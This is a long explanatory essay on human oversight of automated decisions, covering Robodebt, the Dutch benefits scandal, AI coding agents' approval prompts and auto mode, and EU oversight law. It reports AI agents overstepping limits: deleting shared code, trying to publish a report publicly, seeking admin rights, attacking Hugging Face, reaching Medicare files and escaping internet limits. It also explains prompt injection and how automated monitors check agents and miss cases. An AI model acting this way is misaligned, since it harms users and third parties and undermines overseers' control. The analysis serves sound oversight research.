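Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single person's mind to a system of people and machines.

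Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and a system could fail both even if a person reviewed every file. A fully automated benefit system could meet both if it used the right facts and somebody understood it and answered for it.

One way to test tracking is to change a relevant fact and see whether the decision changes. A second woman might also earn A$26,000 a year, but earn A$1,000 every fortnight and hide this while claiming benefits for half the year. She would owe A$4,550. Robodebt would give her the same debt as the first woman, who earned nothing while on benefits. The scheme failed the tracking condition because the debt should depend on what each woman earned while on benefits, and changing that made no difference.

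Whether Robodebt tracked the relevant human reasons depends on which reasons count, and the theory leaves this partly open. The system arguably tracked its designers' wish to save money. But Australian law had already settled which purpose counted by basing benefits on each fortnight's income, so that people received help when they needed it. Officials could not replace that purpose with savings just because ministers had asked for them.

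The Dutch system failed to track reasons in two ways. The model factored in citizenship, which should not have mattered, and the recovery rules did not make the important distinction between a forgotten signature and deliberate fraud.

The results for tracing are less obvious. Some of the officials behind Robodebt understood how averaging worked and knew of the legal advice against it, so the scheme arguably satisfied at least the first half of the condition. It is uncertain whether they also accepted that others could hold them responsible, since some went to considerable lengths to avoid being held responsible. The Dutch reviewers did not understand the scores. The designers knew the model used citizenship, but they may not have known how this would affect a particular family, because the model learned from data. The recovery rules are much easier to trace, because people wrote them, applied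 them and upheld them in court.

A system can therefore satisfy much of the tracing condition and still do harm. Knowing who is responsible helps with blame and perhaps deterrence, but the woman with the false debt also needs someone to cancel it. Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and neither condition has a threshold that a court or auditor could apply. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying that a system is under control.

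### Records, reasons and routes of appeal

A benefit recipient is usually not the operator of the system that assesses her and may not be its user, so the ISO quality model does not clearly cover her ability to intervene. But the two conditions in the ISO/IEC controllability specification fit her situation well. She has to be able to learn what the system has done, which she can do if she is given reasons for the decision, and someone has to act on her correction, which an appeal provides for. Both the reasons and the appeal depend on records.

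A useful explanation can be short. If the first woman's notice had said that the department assumed she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, she would have seen the mistake immediately. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that Robodebt's letters gave no basis for the debts, so people could not judge whether the debts were wrong. Governments sometimes worry that explanations will help fraudsters, which may justify keeping some details of a risk model secret but cannot justify refusing to tell parents which document is missing.

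An authority should record the data and the version of the rules behind each decision, why the system selected the case, and what any reviewer saw. It should also record decisions about the system itself. The law firm's draft advice of 2018 had little effect partly because it was never finalised. The Royal Commission wants officials to finalise such advice within three months or document why they have not. It also wants the Ombudsman to keep a log of his communications with the departments he investigates.

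A good route of appeal leads to a person who can change the outcome. The Royal Commission recommends that the agency should not normally collect a debt while someone disputes it. Otherwise, people may pay money they do not owe just to stop debt collectors from calling. The Commission also recommends publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. These changes would make it harder for the agency to carry on after repeatedly losing the same argument at the tribunal.

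Appeals still depend on people having the time, confidence and understanding to make them. If 2% of people with false debts appeal and all of them win, 98% of the false debts remain. Managers should therefore also check a random sample of debts. If a fifth of the debts are false, a careful check of just 20 has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. That would take a few days' work, and it doesn't rely on the people harmed by the mistake to discover it.

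### What each government had changed by 2026

The Dutch government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. Amnesty International reports that 42,000 people had come forward by June 2021 and that 19,000 of them had received the money. It criticises the scheme for not compensating for discrimination. In 2019 the court changed direction and allowed smaller repayments for smaller errors, which addressed one of the main causes of the harm.

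In December 2022 the Dutch government also opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. The register helps journalists and researchers more than individual parents, because a general description of a model does not explain a particular decision. Data-driven fraud profiling has not ended. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* reports that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination. European law has its own tests of whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved in a decision.

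In Australia, a court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million for robodebt victims in 2021. They obtained a second one after the Royal Commission revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The compensation averages A$3,800 per person across about 125,000 claimants. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

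Few people have faced personal consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer anybody for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. The investigators did look at people higher up, whereas in Tempe the blame fell on the person nearest to the machine.

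The Commission also reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. These changes close two of the gaps that allowed Robodebt to go ahead. Proposals for automated decisions have moved more slowly. The government promised only to consider a common legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) was still raising the matter in April 2026.

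Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes, and he calls for broader measures. The history of Robodebt supports this. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which did not run the scheme, gave the right advice before it began, but it went ahead because senior people wanted the savings.

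Newer systems may also repeat the loss of human control. According to the opinion piece in The New Daily, staff who use one existing assessment program enter the data but cannot override its decision, and the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance plans something similar for calculating support packages. Even the tribunal could only order a new assessment, which the program would again decide. That would help a person whose data were wrong, but it would not correct a fault in the program's rules, such as the one in Robodebt.

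## AI agents that act on computers for their users

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It chooses its own steps, so the user cannot know them all beforehand. Users can change how much the agent decides for them several times in an afternoon, a choice unavailable to the Australian staff who cannot override their assessment program.

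Suppose an office manager asks an agent to organize three years of supplier contracts. At first it only reads the files and proposes a plan, which is assistance on the ISO/IEC scale. She accepts the plan and approves each change, so the work is now partly automated. After forty sensible requests, she lets the agent continue without asking and goes to lunch. For that hour, it runs at close to high automation. When she returns, she sees it renaming the wrong folder and stops it. She has used one product at three levels, so a vendor that states a single level of automation for such a product is describing its default setting.

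### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name each level after what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions and waits | Runs the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan or the results, and can take over at any time |
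| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for preferences and expert knowledge | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Says yes or no, or supplies something missing, such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

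These level numbers do not match those for cars or those on other scales for agents. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the driving levels, and its level 4 agent works continuously while a person can override it, whereas Feng's level 4 agent stops and waits for approval.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can be designed to ask for approval before every step, so better agents need not be less supervised. A simple agent can also run unattended if its job is narrow. But when users can turn approval off, the developer decides only the default level of autonomy and its outer limits.

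Like the driving levels, the scale describes roles, not behaviour. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading knows less about what is happening than an observer who reads the log. Feng and colleagues call such approval rubber-stamping and leave open how to prevent it. Their roles may also be unintuitive to users. In a pilot survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), participants found the roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers instead used a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

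Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find that level, a tester would run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it succeeds, which shows the least involvement it needs. A company buying the agent would also want to know whether employees can switch that involvement off.

### The controls in current products

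Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, has most of the controls that users of such products now meet:

- An approval prompt shows the next action and waits for a yes or no. If nobody answers, nothing happens.
- A permission rule settles the answer in advance, for instance by always allowing a program that tidies the layout of code.
- Automatic approval lets the agent continue without asking. The user can either skip the checks altogether or have a second AI system check the actions.
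- Interruption stops the agent in the middle of its work, so that the user can redirect it.
- Undo restores an earlier state. Programmers normally keep old versions of their files, so they can reverse most edits, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which agents may freely edit files in the user's own project, but must ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The restriction on writing is meant to keep an agent from changing its own settings without permission, including those that decide when it has to ask.

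Anthropic's "auto mode" approves actions automatically but checks some of them first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing within the project need no check. Riskier actions go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, this filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions, which reduced that figure to 0.4%.

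The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. This is a good fallback, but it involves the user only after the agent has gone wrong several times, and she may not have been following its work.

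### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people use these controls, based on millions of interactions. A "turn" in the table is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

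The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users still decide most of what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, separates planning decisions, such as what to build, from execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. A user can therefore control the goal while knowing little about how the agent is pursuing it.

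Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Such questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, like a driverless taxi that misreads a scene with high confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

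All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and outsiders cannot check them against the original records. Claude itself classified much of the data, including the reasons for stops and interruptions. Anthropic has some incentive to show that people can safely supervise its agent with fewer prompts, because prompts slow the agent down. The company does publish limits, including that the data covers one provider and mostly one kind of work, and that Claude tended to overestimate how often a human was involved.

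### Two hundred prompts a day

A user who answers 200 approval prompts a day, at five seconds each, spends about 17 minutes on them. Reading each one properly might take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a day. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, the user would see one about every five days, and few people would spend 100 minutes a day looking for something that rare.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone cannot show that. If only one prompt in 1,000 were for a harmful action, a perfectly attentive user who refused nothing else would approve 99.9%. The relevant measure is how many of the harmful actions users approve.

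Anthropic compared human review with an automatic check in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 143 times (13.6%). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had let through, which leaves 110 that both missed. Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89% to just under 90%.

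As a rough estimate from the illustrative figures, a user would see 46,000 prompts in a year of 230 working days, 46 of them harmful. She would catch about six of these at the testers' rate, and the automatic check would catch about 41.

The gap is probably smaller in real work. The testers were using an environment built for the study, had no code of their own to lose, and knew someone was evaluating them, so they could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would do damage. Still, a careful developer would have to do about six times as well as the testers to match the check.

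The check has done worse on real cases than on the commands in this experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and is arguably a step back for someone who already approves every action carefully.

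A third comparison is weaker because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode figure will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm.

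### Fatigue or a sensible shift to watching

Anthropic has explained the move away from manual approval in two ways. In February it described "a steady accumulation of trust", in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch the agent instead. In August it stressed that people stop reading approval prompts. If fatigue is the main cause, people should get worse at refusing dangerous actions as they see more prompts. If they have sensibly shifted to watching, users who turn on automatic approval should step in when the agent is about to do harm.

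The tester experiment partly supports the fatigue explanation. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, before they had time to get tired. Many people may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of a prompt to run an installation script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

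User review played a part in 105 of those reports. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six reports involved both. Like the Autopilot crashes, these reports cannot show how often things go wrong, but they do show that users often chose automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

People can say no to an agent when they are able to judge what it is asking. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may find plans easier to understand, or plans may be more likely to need changes. Either way, users who reject this many plans have not stopped paying attention altogether.

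The evidence that experienced users watch their agents is that they interrupt 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their agents may also do more in each turn. In Anthropic's later study, an instruction from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about twelve. If new users resemble those novices and experienced users resemble those experts, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. This comparison is crude, because one study measured how long people had used the product and the other how well they knew the task. But it suggests that the increase could disappear if Anthropic counted actions instead of turns.

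In 32% of interruptions, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include preventing a dangerous action, although a few such cases may fall under "corrections". Users were therefore mostly checking whether the work was going well.

In an independent survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing code can help find faults in the finished program, but it cannot reveal that the agent read a password file while writing it. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without reading them, so they were not making up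 for it by checking the remaining approval requests more carefully.

Surprisingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users are more likely both to hear of incidents and to tire of approval prompts. The survey's sample was not representative, and its data were self-reported. But people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true share of developers who approve actions without close review may well be higher.

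Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that people adjust their supervision to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, but also to time pressure, which does not make an action any safer. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If a product offers "always allow" after the tenth click, a user may set a permanent rule only because they are tired.

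On this evidence, experienced users have found a reasonable way to supervise the quality of an agent's work, but not a reliable way to prevent harmful actions. Nobody has directly tested whether users who let an agent run and watch it can prevent such actions, because the August experiment measured only people who answered prompts. A fair test would insert a harmless action that looks dangerous into automatically approved sessions and record how many users stop it and how soon. It should include the long sessions, because few people can watch anything closely for 45 minutes.

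### Rules that users write, and defaults that companies set

People who write rules in advance, to avoid both constant watching and tired clicking through approval requests, often make them very broad. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

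User-written permission rules may offer little more protection than approval prompts. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, which included actions nobody had requested. Salerno and colleagues, summarising the result, write that participants' own rules blocked fewer of these actions than either individual approval or automated review. Participants explicitly approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. They had no professional software background, so the problem is not confined to programmers.

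Approval prompts are hard to judge partly because each one shows a single action. Reading a customer list may be fine, and so may posting a file to a shared website, but not if the file contains the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences, which would give the user a basis for judging the request.

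On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In late October, it began extending this default to most of its other apps on those plans. Given how few testers noticed a dangerous command, the change probably makes the average user safer. But the agent now keeps working when nobody is paying attention, and the user's safety then depends on a check she has never seen and cannot easily evaluate.

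Anthropic also reports that business customers in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. That is a legitimate reason to offer the mode, but it also gives Anthropic a commercial interest in it, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the safety tests. In the meantime, companies can keep approval prompts for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would prompt the user four times, few enough for a person to read each request properly. These actions are hard to identify reliably, because an agent or a check that is wrong about an action's consequences will also be wrong about whether a prompt is needed.

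### Borrowed access and planted instructions

An agent usually acts with its user's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that prove who the user is. If an office manager can read the payroll and email every supplier, her agent may be able to do both. The mail server cannot distinguish the agent's messages from hers. The agent's mistakes can therefore affect everything that hers could, and it can make them faster than she could.

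Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may go further than the user wants in order to finish the job. It may misunderstand what an action affects. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted. Or it may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this last case in practice but tests for it.

Anthropic's records of its own staff's work include three cases in which an agent had the technical means to act but not the user's consent. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. Another could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. When someone asked a third for read-only access to billing data, it sought full administrative control. This gap between means and consent is why Salerno and colleagues want products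 to separate what an agent may do from what the user intended.

Automatic checks also have difficulty determining what a user has consented to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but gave too much weight to something the user had said. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history, which a human colleague would probably know or ask about.

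The third reason is prompt injection, which is possible because an agent reads text that its user did not write. Suppose a supplier's email to the office manager contains an instruction, hidden in the small print, for any AI reading it to forward all contracts to another address. A person would ignore the instruction or find it suspicious. A language model receives the manager's request and the email as the same kind of text, and may mistake the email's instruction for hers. The attacker needs no password, because the agent is already logged in.

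Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar automatic reviewer. The result reflects the models more than the reviewer, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. The evaluation did not include the protections built into either company's browser extension.

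A stop button gives little protection against actions that an agent completes before its user notices them. If an agent forwards contracts it should not have shared, the email is sent in a second, and the manager using the agent may notice an hour later, if at all. By then she can only prevent further messages. If she approves all of the agent's actions automatically, she also has no chance to refuse before the email is sent.

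Some safeguards have to be in place before the agent acts. The manager can give the agent a copy of the contracts folder instead of her whole account, and let it draft emails but not send them. Programmers can run an agent in a sandbox, an environment from which it cannot reach other systems. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new task may require access to something else outside the sandbox, and people under time pressure will be tempted to allow too much. The developers in Wu's survey seem to want limits of this kind. More than half of their answers about what would make them grant more autonomy called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

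The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve aspects of risk, including how much an agent can access and whether its actions can be reversed. A high score on any one of them makes the whole agent high-risk, so an agent that can empty a bank account is rated high-risk even if it scores low on the other eleven. That rule is sound. The framework is less convincing when it gives the lowest risk score for autonomy to agents that need a person in the loop for every action, because that person may be contributing very little after two hundred prompts.

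### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known incidents of 2026 had little to do with approval prompts, because some happened during tests and training, when no customer was present to answer a prompt. The incidents are still useful evidence about timing.

| What happened | When | When the company found out or told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |
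| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people | June | OpenAI learned of it in August |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access | 20 September | OpenAI had disclosed it by 25 September |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. The attack was already over by 14 July, so switching off every OpenAI agent that day would not have prevented any of it. With the Medicare files, the delay was at least a month.

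The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking ability. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's three cases also arose in tests, which had been misconfigured. The September incident occurred in a training run. In tests and training, developers may deliberately give a model difficult or hostile tasks and leave out some of a product's safeguards, so these cases can't show how often an agent will misbehave on an office computer. But the affected organisations were real, and a test that can reach the internet needs supervision at least as good as a product's.

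People cannot supervise so many agents by eye. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One person would need about 97 hours to glance at them all for five seconds each. As with the driverless taxis, a person can serve far fewer systems when many need attention at once. Automated monitoring has to read the messages and files first and alert someone with the authority to stop the agents in time to act.

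OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside access and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

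Pausing agents is also a strong form of intervention, because it stops even those whose faults nobody has found yet. But it is expensive, and a company can use it only after something has alerted it to a problem. Both companies have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Whether this shortens the delay will depend on what the evaluators can see and when. If they read the records of a test a week after it ends, they may explain the next attack well without having had a chance to stop it.

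## What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union legally requires human oversight for some uses of AI, but companies that sell AI agents still decide most of what their users can supervise. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who receives a public benefit. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions about people that a computer makes by itself.

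The AI Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover a European version of Robodebt. The GDPR does cover automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate safety rules.

### What a person must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly regulates the product, so it binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The text as amended in July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

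Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Software that prioritises emergency calls needs stronger measures than software that marks schoolwork, even at the same level of automation, because a dispatcher may have seconds to notice that a call has been given too low a priority, while a school has weeks to correct a mark. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

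The people who oversee the system must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here are for a teacher who oversees exam-marking software.

| The person must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it marks long answers badly, and she can see if the average mark suddenly drops |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a mark only because the software gave it |
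| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80%" is the student's mark or the software's confidence in it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She changes a 4 to a 7, or marks a paper herself |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops a run, and no half-finished results reach the students |

Three of these abilities depend heavily on what the teacher knows, so the list is broader than the ISO measures of whether a product lets people intervene. But Article 14 does not mention time. If the software takes an hour to stop and the results go out after ten minutes, the stop button works too late to help her. A court might decide that this is not "effective" oversight, but the provider would have to infer that from the word "effectively" alone.

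The Act's duty on automation bias is also weak, because it requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the law and question whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness. Their doubt is reasonable, since warnings alone seem to do little to help doctors who read X-rays with AI.

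A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%. The true figure will usually lie in between, because even people who work separately may be fooled by the same lookalike.

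EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

### What the organisation using the system must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a teacher who fully understands marking software still cannot oversee it if her head teacher forbids her to change marks. Robodebt's clerks lacked this authority, since they could not change the averaging rule.

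The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, at least six months in most cases. Six months would be too short for benefit decisions, since Robodebt raised debts from several years earlier.

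The article sets no staffing level and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A school could give one well-trained teacher 4,000 papers to oversee in a weekend and claim that it has complied, while the provider may have designed the product for someone with time to read each paper. If the teacher misses a wrong mark, the school and the provider could each say the other was responsible. The provider therefore has good reason to state in the instructions how much work one person can handle.

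### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

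One reason to wait is that the Act is too general to design a product from. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says harmonised standards translate the legal requirements into technical specifications, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards. In October 2025 they adopted what the *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work.

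DIN, the German standards body, published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, five days after the original deadline. The draft, cited here as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a public comment deadline of 7 October. The text can change before CEN and CENELEC adopt it.

The draft's table of contents is promising because it covers several things that Article 14 leaves out. DIN lists clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases in which nobody could technically intervene in real time. It also lists clauses on testing for automation bias, in addition to awareness of it, and on the independence of the people who review biometric matches. How useful these clauses are will depend on whether they set limits that a product can fail to meet.

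### When a person's part in a decision counts

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning oversight of AI can draw on this law.

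Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the GDPR's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "confirm" on each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, ruling that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

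The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether somebody will repay a loan. After a lender refused one person a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

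The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it under these rules if it had made no decision. They left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

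So a human signature at the end of a process does not take it outside Article 22. But the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it. If a bank's staff follow the score in 97 of 100 cases, that rate alone does not show whether they are thinking about each case, as with users who approve nearly all of an agent's requests. It would help to know what the staff decided before they saw the score, or what they do when someone deliberately shows them a wrong one.

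### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws of this kind rest on a mistake. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do what the policies ask of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. He also argued that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives false reassurance and makes flawed systems look legitimate.

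A human review requirement is meant to protect claimants, but it can make it easier for a benefits office to buy a model known to make many false accusations. Without a reviewer, the office would have to defend the model. If a reviewer is in place, the office can promise that a person checks every case, and both the office and the vendor can blame her for any false accusation she misses.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has similar doubts. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, questions six assumptions behind human oversight. Two of them are that a system will be used only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over to a person in unusual cases. A system may have no mechanism for handing over, even when it detects uncertainty. The EDPS would like a benefits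 system to alert an official when someone's income records conflict with what they declared. Robodebt's software was very good at detecting such conflicts, but it treated them as debts.

Three more assumptions concern the person's influence: that automation does not affect human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, and that the person has the authority to decide. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the ratings. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default if people rely on it heavily. This recommendation is sensible, although frequent agreement is as ambiguous here as it was at the bank.

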